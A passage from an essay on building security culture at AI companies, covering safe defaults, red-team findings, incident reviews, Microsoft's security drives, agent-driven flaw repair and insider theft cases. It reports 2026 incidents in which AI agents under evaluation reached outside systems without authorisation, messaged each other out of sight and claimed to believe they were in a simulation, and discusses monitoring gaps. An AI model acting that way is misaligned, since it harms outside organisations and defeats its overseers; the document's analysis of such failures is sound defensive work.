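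Kirlappos and colleagues recommend learning from workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them. A workaround shows where a rule doesn't fit the job, but it may not be secure. For example, someone might move files on a memory stick and then delete them, but an attacker can often recover deleted files. A company should therefore find out what a researcher needed when they used a workaround, such as a free machine on a Thursday night, and provide it more safely.

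### What ten minutes a day costs

Suppose a control takes ten minutes a day from each of 300 researchers. That is 50 hours a day, the working time of about six full-time researchers at eight hours each. The security department can easily overlook this lost time because it comes out of other people's budgets. Kirlappos and colleagues say that organisations still do not track how much effort security takes.

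Suppose that engineers can replace the control with a safe default, a setting that protects people unless they deliberately change it. If the default adds no daily steps for researchers, the company recovers the time spent building it within 20 working days, even if engineers need 1,000 hours to build it.

In practice, a default will sometimes get in the way, for example by stopping a job from downloading a dataset. But even if each researcher lost an hour a month to such interruptions, the total would be 3,600 hours a year, less than a third of the time the daily procedure takes.

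Skipped steps may matter more than lost time. If 95 per cent of researchers follow the ten-minute procedure on a given day, 15 of the 300 do not. That adds up to 3,450 unprotected actions a year, and a thief may need only one. A safe default also protects people who forget, are in a hurry or have never read the policy.

### Safe defaults

Schneier, in *Stop Trying to Fix the User*, argues that designers should build security that works whatever people do, instead of trying to change what people do. Some field evidence supports this. Nineteen of the people interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues said they behaved securely because it took little effort or came with some other change at work. One was about to move to a wing without assigned desks, where staff could not leave papers out because they didn't know where they would be sitting the next day.

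An AI company could start with a risky action that researchers often take, such as copying a checkpoint to run tests overnight. If researchers do this because the company's machines are busy, the company could reserve some machines for short jobs. Researchers would still type the same command to start a job, but engineers would then change it so that it opens the model through a guarded interface, blocks internet access and deletes temporary files when the job ends.

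Some researchers will need an exception to a default. A named person should be able to grant one within, say, an hour, and it should expire automatically. The security team should review the exceptions every month to find defaults that are wrong, such as one that forty people have asked to be exempted from.

AI companies have begun to use defaults of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes setting computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody allows it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) required stronger isolation for every job in the affected research environment and at first denied all outgoing connections. Deciding which connections to allow again is harder than justifying a full block right after an incident, and researchers will go back to workarounds if those decisions take months.

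A default can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a configuration mistake had left them with internet access. Anthropic said it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. The mistake exposed everyone who trusted the default, and nobody had much reason to check it.

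The remedy is to test the default automatically. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. Checking only when engineers first build the environment is not enough because, as OpenAI explains, gaps often appear later, through human error, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or because somebody changes a system without realising that it matters for security. A check that runs before each job takes researchers no time and catches most of these gaps, provided that a failed check stops the job from starting.

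### Fifty-six flaws and few new habits

Some decisions, such as whether a new tool should have access to training data, can't become defaults because they need judgement. Companies often try to improve this judgement with a penetration test, in which a red team attacks a product and reports how it got in. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices*, followed a software team for a year to see what such a test changed.

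The team had 37 members in seven small groups on three continents. They used Scrum, in which self-organising groups develop software in short cycles. Consultants spent two months attacking the product and reported 56 flaws, 24 of them critical. Of 12 people who then answered a questionnaire, eight had not yet looked at the consultants' results. The consultants later taught a three-day workshop to 23 team members, who found it absorbing.

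The team fixed about 77 per cent of the flaws within two months of the workshop, and nearly all of them eventually. But when the researchers interviewed 14 team members six to ten months after the workshop, none could name a specific change in how they worked. One group had added a few general reminders to a checklist, such as to consider whether a feature might introduce new flaws. Meeting notes recorded the repairs but no wider discussion of security.

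Most interviewees said they had become more aware of security, and several called the workshop an eye-opener. If the researchers had relied only on feedback forms from the last day, the workshop would have looked like a success.

The most useful finding is that managers monitored the number of open flaws, so developers reduced it. Managers didn't ask for secure design, which they regarded as the developers' responsibility, and they gave no extra time for it. One developer said that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice". Another, asked who was responsible for the product's security, thought it might be everyone.

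*Can Security Become a Routine* (Poller et al., 2017), a later paper on what is evidently the same team, adds that members acknowledged that change was still needed but defended the structure that prevented it. They handled flaws during the period set aside for stabilising a release and developed features as before.

The study followed one team without a comparison group, and fewer than half the team's members answered either questionnaire. But the researchers stayed for a year and read the team's records as well as asking for opinions, so the study is better evidence about habits than most research on security training. An AI company that hires a red team should expect the listed flaws to get fixed. If it also wants better designs, its managers have to discuss security in the meetings where they set deadlines and include time for it in the plan.

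### Specialists and champions

Türpe and colleagues point out that nobody in the team had the job of speaking up for security. A company can fill this gap by placing a security specialist in a research team. The specialist still belongs to the security department but attends the team's planning meetings and hears about a new tool before anyone has built it. She can approve small exceptions on the spot, help engineers build a safer route when many people want the same exception, and tell her department which rules cause trouble.

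Much of the case for embedding security specialists in teams comes from what goes wrong without them. At the company Kirlappos and colleagues studied, one new employee waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. By then he was about to leave the team. A specialist in the team could have chased his request in the first week. She might also notice when an engineer is about to make a change that affects security without realising it, which is one of the causes OpenAI lists. But neither source includes a test of the effect of embedding specialists, and Türpe and Poller (2017) still described collaboration between Scrum teams and security experts as a promising direction for research.

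A security specialist who works with a research team every day may come to care about its deadlines as much as its members do. The security department can help prevent this by deciding her pay and promotion and by moving her to another team every year or two.

Specialists are also scarce. If 300 researchers work in 30 teams and each specialist covers three teams, the company needs ten specialists. Many companies therefore train a volunteer in each team as a security champion. A champion is an ordinary researcher or engineer who knows the common problems, raises security when the team plans a project, and knows whom to call about harder questions. Thirty champions who each spend half a day a week on this use the time of three full-time people, half as much as the ten-minute control took.

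People already learn about security from those around them. Of the 118 employees, 57 said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 20 said colleagues' actions encouraged them to behave securely. One had a colleague who swapped the mouse buttons and turned the screen upside down on any computer left unlocked.

The quality of this informal teaching depends on the teacher. The three managers in the study had received no security training, although managers decided who could access data. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that teams can develop separate "micro-cultures", each with its own idea of what is safe. Training a champion in every team and bringing the champions together regularly should reduce these differences.

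Champions fail in predictable ways. If a champion's manager doesn't count the half day as work, the champion gives it up as soon as a deadline approaches. The rest of the team may also decide that security is now the champion's responsibility alone. And a volunteer with two days' training may reassure people instead of asking a specialist, so companies should praise champions for passing questions on.

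### Ninety minutes on an evaluation cluster

A security champion can run a threat-modelling session at the start of a project, when the design is still a diagram that takes minutes to change. Changing a system that 50 people already use may take weeks.

Suppose a company is planning an evaluation cluster, a group of machines on which researchers test new models. Each job loads a checkpoint, runs the model on a set of tasks in a closed environment, marks the answers and writes a log to shared storage. An outside supplier provides some of the tasks. The champion invites a researcher who will run evaluations, the engineer who will maintain the machines and a security specialist.

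They spend the first fifteen minutes drawing the system, with an arrow wherever data or commands pass from one part to another. Next they list the assets and ask who might want to harm or misuse each one. Then they follow the arrows to see how that could happen, and write down the easiest fix that would block the path. After an hour they might have this table.

| Asset | Adversary | Path | Cheapest fix |
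|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief with a researcher's login | A job copies the checkpoint to shared storage | Let jobs query the model without reading the file |
| Other organisations' computers | The model under test | Somebody leaves the environment open to the internet | Test the connection before each job, and refuse to start if it works |
| Passwords and keys | The model, or anyone who can read the logs | An earlier job leaves a key behind | Issue a key for each job that expires when the job ends |
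| Trustworthy results | A careless or dishonest supplier | A supplied task contains altered answers or hidden instructions | Check a sample of tasks, and keep the answers on a separate machine |

The champion should also ask the researcher what she will do when the cluster is full. If she says she will use her own cloud account, the team has found a fifth path that isn't on the diagram.

The team uses the last half hour to choose what to do first. Suppose it guesses that the connection test takes 16 hours to build and cuts the yearly chance of an accident on outside computers from 10 to 1 per cent. The guarded interface for weights takes 400 hours and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but a theft would do 20 times as much harm as an accident. If an accident counts as one unit of harm, the test prevents 0.09 units a year on average and the interface prevents 0.30. The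 test prevents about 7.5 times as much harm per hour of work, so the team should build it first. It should then build the interface, which prevents more than three times as much harm in total.

The guesses may be badly wrong, but writing them down lets a colleague say which one she doubts. Each fix then needs an owner and a date, or it will end up like the checklist reminders in Türpe's study.

The session may be useful mainly because it brings together people with different knowledge. OpenAI reports that in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed in unauthorised messages to one another. An evaluation researcher might see an impossible task as a measurement flaw, while a security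 specialist who heard about it could ask what a persistent system would do when it ran out of permitted options. Anthropic now advises evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable before they start.

### Reviewing incidents without blame

When something goes wrong, a company needs to find out why, and the people who know are often those who made the mistakes. In a blameless review, staff can describe what they did without risking punishment for an honest error, though deliberate harm is handled separately. The reviewers first write a timeline of what each person knew at each point, then ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time and change whatever made it seem so. A few months later, someone checks that the changes have been made.

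The shadow-security study shows why protection from punishment helps. The company's security chief promised that nobody would identify participants or follow up on what they said, and 43 people then described unapproved ways of getting past a security measure. Fewer would probably have told him in person. People also need to see that speaking up has some effect. Eight participants said concerns they had reported seemed to go unnoticed.

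OpenAI's incident shows what can happen when a report does not reach the right people. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet without permission, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that responders to a June alert traced the suspicious activity to the agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. It did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first observation.

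Before blaming the on-call staff, a reviewer should ask whether they knew what the other team had seen in May, because two weak warnings can be much more alarming together. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a test environment is seriously insecure, and that each warning is ten times as likely in an insecure environment as in a secure one. Someone who sees one warning should put the chance at about 9 per cent, rising to about 50 per cent if they see both and the warnings are independent. If two teams see one warning each, both can reasonably carry on even though the company as a whole has good reason to stop. A simple fix would be a shared log of odd observations that on-call staff must read before dismissing an alert.

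A reviewer should also count the false alarms. The staff's decision looks more reasonable if they had investigated 500 alerts that month and 499 were harmless than if they had investigated only two. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but it made that judgement with hindsight. It also helps to ask whether on-call staff could stop an expensive evaluation on their own authority, and what would have happened to them if the alarm had proved false.

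Anthropic instead discovered its incidents through a search it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that, by the company's own account, the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July had occurred in April and gone undetected for roughly three months. Casar concluded that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents.

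Anthropic's account largely supports Casar's criticism. The company had been strengthening its defences since April, but says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic later explained that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. It found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

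Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare events, though it is a reasonable way to estimate how often common ones happen. The four incidents involved seven test runs in all. If a company picks 1 per cent of its transcripts at random, it has about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the seven. At 10 per cent the chance rises to 52 per cent, and a reviewer still has to recognise what the transcript shows.

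Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. When a company and its supplier share an environment, each can easily assume that the other is watching it, a problem Türpe's developers would have recognised. The contract should therefore name the person who reads the logs.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, citing the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief, and said it should not have made such strong claims from their statements. Disclosing quickly was right, since the affected organisations needed to know. But a company that blames a wrong setting in the first week may close its review before anyone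 asks a harder question, so reviewers should label early findings as provisional and set a date to revisit them.

People find it harder to be candid about an incident when others are looking for someone to blame. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read her account may leave things out, though the public has a fair claim to know what happened. Outside reviewers can help staff speak candidly and help the public learn what happened. OpenAI published its report alongside one by METR, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

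Reviewing an accident can also uncover habits unrelated to it. Anthropic found that when its automatic monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also slip a few environments with known faults into the reviewers' queue each month and count how many they let through.

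## Do company-wide security drives leave a lasting change?

Champions, safe defaults and incident reviews improve security gradually. After a serious scare, a company's leaders may instead take hundreds of people off their normal work to fix as many security flaws as possible in a few weeks. Such a drive can remove a lot of flaws, but most of the staff then go back to the work that produced those flaws.

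Suppose a company's engineers add 50 flaws a month and fix 30, and a drive clears the whole backlog of 1,000. If nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 20 a month and returns to 1,000 in just over four years. If the drive also raises monthly fixes to 50, the backlog stays near zero. The company looks equally secure on the last day of the drive in both cases, so only later evidence can show whether the drive had a lasting effect.

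### Microsoft since 2002

Microsoft has the longest record of company-wide security drives. In January 2002, after several worms had spread through the company's software, Bill Gates emailed all staff about Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should choose security. The Windows division then stopped developing new features for about two months. Thousands of people took security training, wrote threat models and searched existing code for flaws.

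Microsoft's security review missed some flaws, including the one the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. That flaw was also present in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released after the review.

The more lasting result was the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft made compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Engineers had to take regular training, write a threat model while designing a product, run tools that look for risky code, and pass a security review before release. Teams had to pass the review even if they had forgotten what they learned in 2002.

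In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported on how hackers linked to China had read senior American officials' email in 2023. It found that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and "requires an overhaul", as Warren reported for The Verge. The board also cited Gates's email and concluded that the company had drifted from it.

According to the board's report, Microsoft was supposed to regularly replace the keys it used to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Staff did this by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm to alert staff that a key created in 2016 still worked. The hackers obtained that key, so they could forge passes of their own.

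Their decision to stop is understandable, because an outage annoys customers at once and nobody notices the theft that a new key prevents. A pause of a few weeks to automate the replacements would have been reasonable, but the pause lasted until the hackers used the key.

The Security Development Lifecycle also suited Microsoft's later cloud business poorly. It concentrates on software before release, but a cloud service's keys, accounts and forgotten test systems need attention every day. Microsoft had also broken up its central Trustworthy Computing group in 2014 and moved much of the work into other departments, which may have left fewer people with the standing to object. Nobody knows how much each change contributed.

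### Pay, appraisals and the latest report

Microsoft had already started a new drive, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. It expanded the initiative in *Security above all else* (2024), after the board's findings and a second attack, this one by a group the company calls Midnight Blizzard.

This time Microsoft gave employees a personal reason to take part. Warren reports that it tied senior leaders' pay to security goals. Every employee also has a "Security Core Priority" in their performance review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. The Verge reports that staff have to show what they have done about security. For technical staff, this includes considering security from the start of a project and giving products safe default settings.

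Appraisals happen every year, so they are harder to forget than an email. But they reward work that an employee can describe to a manager. An engineer who fixes an alarming flaw can easily describe the repair, while a colleague who designed her system to prevent the flaw may have nothing to report.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the initiative's fourth, lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives the year before. If there are still 28, ten are in none of these groups.

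Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97 per cent of the company's user-device pairs. The company has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. These are large improvements, but the remaining exceptions can still matter. At a company with a million user-device pairs, 0.03 per cent is 300 pairs, and Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an old test account that lacked a second login step.

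Microsoft's most useful lesson is that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". A daily automated check on the age of every signing key would have found the 2016 key years before the hackers used it. Microsoft has also started to build limits into its engineers' tools. Its default settings stop 83 per cent of its software pipelines from fetching components from unapproved sources.

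Microsoft's evidence about culture is weaker. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees completed compulsory training, but the trial at UC San Diego Health showed that completing a course may change little. The company's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) says that engineers' feelings about security had improved by nine points since February 2024, but people whose appraisals include security have some reason to answer such a survey favourably.

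Staffing figures are also difficult to interpret. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) claims the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and a 2026 Microsoft press release gives 35,000. This suggests that the company had not returned the engineers to their previous work. However, 34,000 full-time equivalents could mean 68,000 people who each spent half their time on security, and the total could include work they would have done anyway.

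Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim that SFI is the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft didn't halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. That is a fair criticism of how Microsoft advertised SFI. A halt is a good sign that leaders are serious, but the compulsory review probably did more for security in 2010 than the two-month halt in 2002.

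### The drives of 2026

The AI companies' drives are only months old. Anthropic's began in early April 2026 because its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the engineers' move as a response to that summer's incidents, but by Anthropic's account most teams had finished by early summer.

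During the drive, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It retired old shared services and made its internal services verify one another's identity. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. This is better than ending a drive on a fixed date, which would let teams return with the security work unfinished.

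Like Microsoft's lifecycle, the drive worked mainly on the places its designers had thought of, and so it missed evaluations run by outside partners.

Anthropic held a second halt that April, which resembles Microsoft's of 2002 more closely. It froze changes to the environments in which it trains models for roughly a month, because staff were producing them faster than anyone could vet them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and repaired ones had to pass a new review before being used in another training run. The main purpose was to stop models from learning to cheat, but the method of stopping work, repairing faults and leaving behind a check that people can't skip also suits security.

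OpenAI's drive came after the Hugging Face incident. *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people examined over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company told staff that the work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. These figures come from OpenAI, which advertises its security tools on the same page. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* describes the company's wider push into that market.

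Teams presumably knew about many of the 53 issues already, since OpenAI began by collecting existing findings into one list. If so, the number shows both how quickly people can work when their managers remove obstacles and how large the backlog was.

OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its engineers. They were almost certainly "product" engineers, the company's term as relayed by The Tribune, rather than "production" engineers, the term Reuters' source used. TechRadar writes that a quarter of the company's developers set aside "some time", so the reassignment may not have been full-time. None of these reports says whether the engineers were among the 250 people.

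OpenAI also made changes that burden its work every day. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. When the monitors raise their most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On-call staff no longer need to prove that something is wrong before they stop an expensive run. The rule will be most valuable if staff still follow it a year from now, after dozens of false alarms.

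Outsiders have checked only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. In November OpenAI announced another internal sprint, which may mean that the work is becoming a habit or that the first sprint left a great deal to do.

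### How agents find, sort and repair flaws

OpenAI wants to turn its sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory, in which AI agents do most of the routine work. The agents first build an inventory by matching running systems to their code and to the teams responsible for them. They then scan the code, using a threat model as a guide, and add their findings to existing reports from people and other tools. Finally, they sort and test the combined findings and repair the flaws.

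| Step | What the agents do | OpenAI's figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Grade each finding and merge duplicates | 37% of findings were duplicates | How many real flaws the scans missed |
| Test | Try to reproduce the flaw in a temporary, isolated copy of the system | 19.5% reproduced; 0.81% false positives afterwards | Whether the other findings were wrong or hard to test |
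| Assign | Send the flaw to the team that owns the system | 90.6% of assignments accepted | Whether that team repaired it |
| Repair | Write a patch and test it against the running service | 0.53% of fixes rolled back | Whether every remaining fix stopped the attack |

At first, the agents' severity grades were too broad and varied with the wording of their instructions, so OpenAI recorded what human reviewers would have decided and tested the agents against those decisions. It also stopped sending findings to teams until the agents got better at spotting duplicates. Engineers reviewed small batches by hand and removed manual steps only as the results improved.

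Later checks found that some patches engineers had merged into the code had not reached every machine. A flaw can then be listed as fixed while attackers can still use it. OpenAI now has people review important changes and independently check fixes after release.

Finding flaws with agents is becoming cheap. In a test on the Linux operating system, OpenAI's agents examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 and turned 948 into working attacks, at about $1,280 each. The headline of The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) goes further, since the company's quoted figure of 948 counts attacks, not patches. The agents reproduced 75 per cent of the Linux findings but only 19.5 per cent of those in OpenAI's sprint, probably because one operating system is easier to copy than a hundred connected services.

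Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, looks for flaws in free software that volunteers often maintain. By 25 October it had produced 1,995 findings and 679 patches, of which 466 had been accepted, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026). The other 1,316 findings still had no fix.

Trail of Bits also examined more than 130 of the merged changes and found 21 regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), or up to 16 for every 100 changes. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.53 per cent, because Trail of Bits counted every regression it could find, including failed tests, while OpenAI counted only the fixes it withdrew.

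### Do agents build habits or replace them?

Agents could well improve the way engineers think about security. Feedback on security usually comes late or never. An agent that reviews a change within minutes and demonstrates an attack the change allows teaches the engineer something that previously required a course or a break-in. OpenAI's agents also record what they learn about each system in a shared file. Such files could become the realistic case studies that Bellovin found missing from textbooks.

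Agents can also take over the work that makes people resent security. Brockman writes that AI sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, which leaves staff more time for judgement. If researchers have limited patience for security, it makes sense to use less of it on duplicate reports.

The opposing argument is that people learn judgement by doing routine work. An engineer who has investigated 200 dull alerts may recognise the odd one, whereas a newcomer who sees only the difficult cases has had less practice. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced all the patches in the company's repair process. An engineer can read a patch for two minutes, approve it, and make the same mistake the following week, confident that an agent will catch it.

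The software team that Türpe and colleagues followed hardly changed how it worked, even though its members made the repairs themselves. A team whose agents also did the repairs would have even less reason to change.

Brockman's own website is a small example of both arguments. He asked ChatGPT to check it, and in about 15 minutes it listed 13 problems, which it then fixed in roughly an hour. He admits he was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings and would not have known offhand how to configure them. The site is safer, and he now knows those settings matter, but he would probably need ChatGPT again for his next site.

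Agents that scan code may be an acceptable replacement for programmers' security habits when it comes to ordinary flaws in code, since a company mainly needs those flaws to disappear. The agents offer much less protection when a researcher describes a training method to a friend at a conference, or asks for access she doesn't need. If managers treat a clean scan as proof that the company is secure, people may pay less attention to those decisions.

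OpenAI's page gives no measure of what its engineers learned. The company could find out by asking a random sample of them to list the weaknesses in a new design before they see the agents' findings. If their lists improve over several months, they are learning from the agents.

### Four measures, and how to game them

A company can tell whether a security drive had a lasting effect only by measuring what happens after attention to it has faded. Four measures are useful, but managers can improve the results on each without improving security.

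| Measure | Sign of lasting change | How to game it | Harder to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat flaws | Engineers stop making mistakes the company has already fixed elsewhere | Search less, or define each type so narrowly that nothing repeats | Fix the definitions in advance and have outsiders search |
| Time to fix | Repairs stay quick after the drive | Start the clock late, stop it before the fix is live, or leave hard cases open | The share of all flaws fixed and retested within 30 days of the first report |
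| Problems reported by their own authors | People admit mistakes before anyone else finds them | Set a quota, which staff fill with trivial reports | The share of serious problems that the author reported first |
| Staffing a year later | People still have time for security | Rename jobs, or add up small fractions of many people's time | The number of people who spend at least half their time on it |

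The average time to fix can even get worse when a company becomes safer. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws, fixes 80 of them in five days each and ignores the other 20. Its average is five days. If it then fixes the other 20 after 200 days, the average rises to 44 days. The share of flaws fixed within 30 days is 80 per cent in both cases, so a manager judged on that share gains nothing by leaving the hard ones open.

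People's reports of their own mistakes are the best guide to culture, because they depend on what people do when nobody has caught them. A raw count of these reports is ambiguous, since it rises both when people become more honest and when they make more mistakes. A better measure is the share of known problems that were reported by the people who caused them. If that share rises from 15 of 50 serious problems one year to 30 of 50 the next, people have probably become more willing to speak up. The measure fails if managers use it to rank teams, because a team can then raise its share by not looking for other people's mistakes.

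Agents can make a fall in two of these measures hard to interpret without the test of unaided engineers. If an agent catches a mistake within a minute, the author has nothing to report, and a company may need fewer security staff because agents do part of their work.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals with deadlines, which the company hopes will make its departments work together. The main security goal in the 19 October 2026 version is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Another goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

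The roadmap's best feature is its log of changes, where Anthropic records its own delays, much as it should want an engineer to report her own mistakes. In May, for example, it postponed the first phase of two research projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it wanted to work on the main list first. One project was to prototype how research would run under extreme security, and the other was to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights.

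However, Anthropic assesses its own progress. On 19 October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" both projects, while acknowledging that the prototype had mostly tested how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, with less work on physical security. The public roadmap also leaves out some details that could help attackers, though all full-time employees and the board can read the full version.

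The public goals include none of the four measures. They describe what Anthropic intends to build, which is easier to announce and tick off than a fall in repeated mistakes. A company could also game the phrase "a strong majority" by completing the 30 easiest items on a list of 40 and claiming success. Anthropic writes in the roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, which could be among the ten left undone.

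A company can also stop meeting a finished goal without noticing once the goal is off its roadmap. Anthropic removed its goal for an internal red team after an automated system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking one or two days for each rather than weeks or months. The comparisons concerned filters that block help with biological weapons, so they are weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's networks. Without the goal, the roadmap no longer commits Anthropic to reporting whether the system still works as well on next year's filters.

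The central records could supply some of the missing measures, because they should show which mistakes recur and who noticed them first. Anthropic could easily get another by retesting the same teams against the April 2026 exit criteria in April 2027, without warning and with an outsider marking the results. If 20 teams had met the criteria in 2026 and only 14 still met them, Anthropic would know that three in ten had slipped, and which ones.

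## How can a company restrict access to secrets without silencing its staff?

Anthropic plans to search records of its AI development for worrying behaviour by employees, which could help it catch someone stealing secrets. The same search could discourage a researcher from writing down that a model seems unsafe. Most measures against insiders carry this risk, partly because a thief and a worried employee may both send internal documents to somebody outside the company.

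### Ding, Li and the hidden recorder

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an insider. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job at a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China.

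In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and in August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence of this was too weak, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He received a prison sentence of 12 months less a day. Later articles carried by NDTV and Mint mention the January verdict but not the August ruling, so their readers could easily think the courts found that he spied for China.

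xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Xuechen Li, one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleges that he admitted in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present, to taking the information.

The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. The order was an emergency measure and did not decide the case. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer feared some of the order's terms could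 make Li incriminate himself.

In June 2026 the same judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there (Konduparty, 2026). The dismissal did not settle whether Li had copied the files.

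OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, planted it about two days earlier, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. They charged him with illegally recording, or trying to record, conversations. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the authorities have not established that any foreign government took part and have yet to prove the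 allegations in court.

Ding's case is the strongest argument for restricting access. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of what he took, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this defence, but if the claim is true, it gives a company good reason to ask how many of those people needed the documents.

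Li's case is weaker evidence for restricting access. He helped to develop and train xAI's Grok model and worked on parts of all its technology, so limiting staff to what they needed for their work would probably have left him with much of the same access. xAI also lists security training, background checks and encrypted laptops among its precautions. If its allegations are true, none of these stopped him, and laptop encryption doesn't protect against an employee who has the password.

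### How the controls work

Access by need means that employees can open only what their current work requires, so their permissions have to expire when that work ends. If one reader in 10,000 leaks on purpose each year, as in the earlier example, cutting a document's readers from 5,000 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from about 39 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

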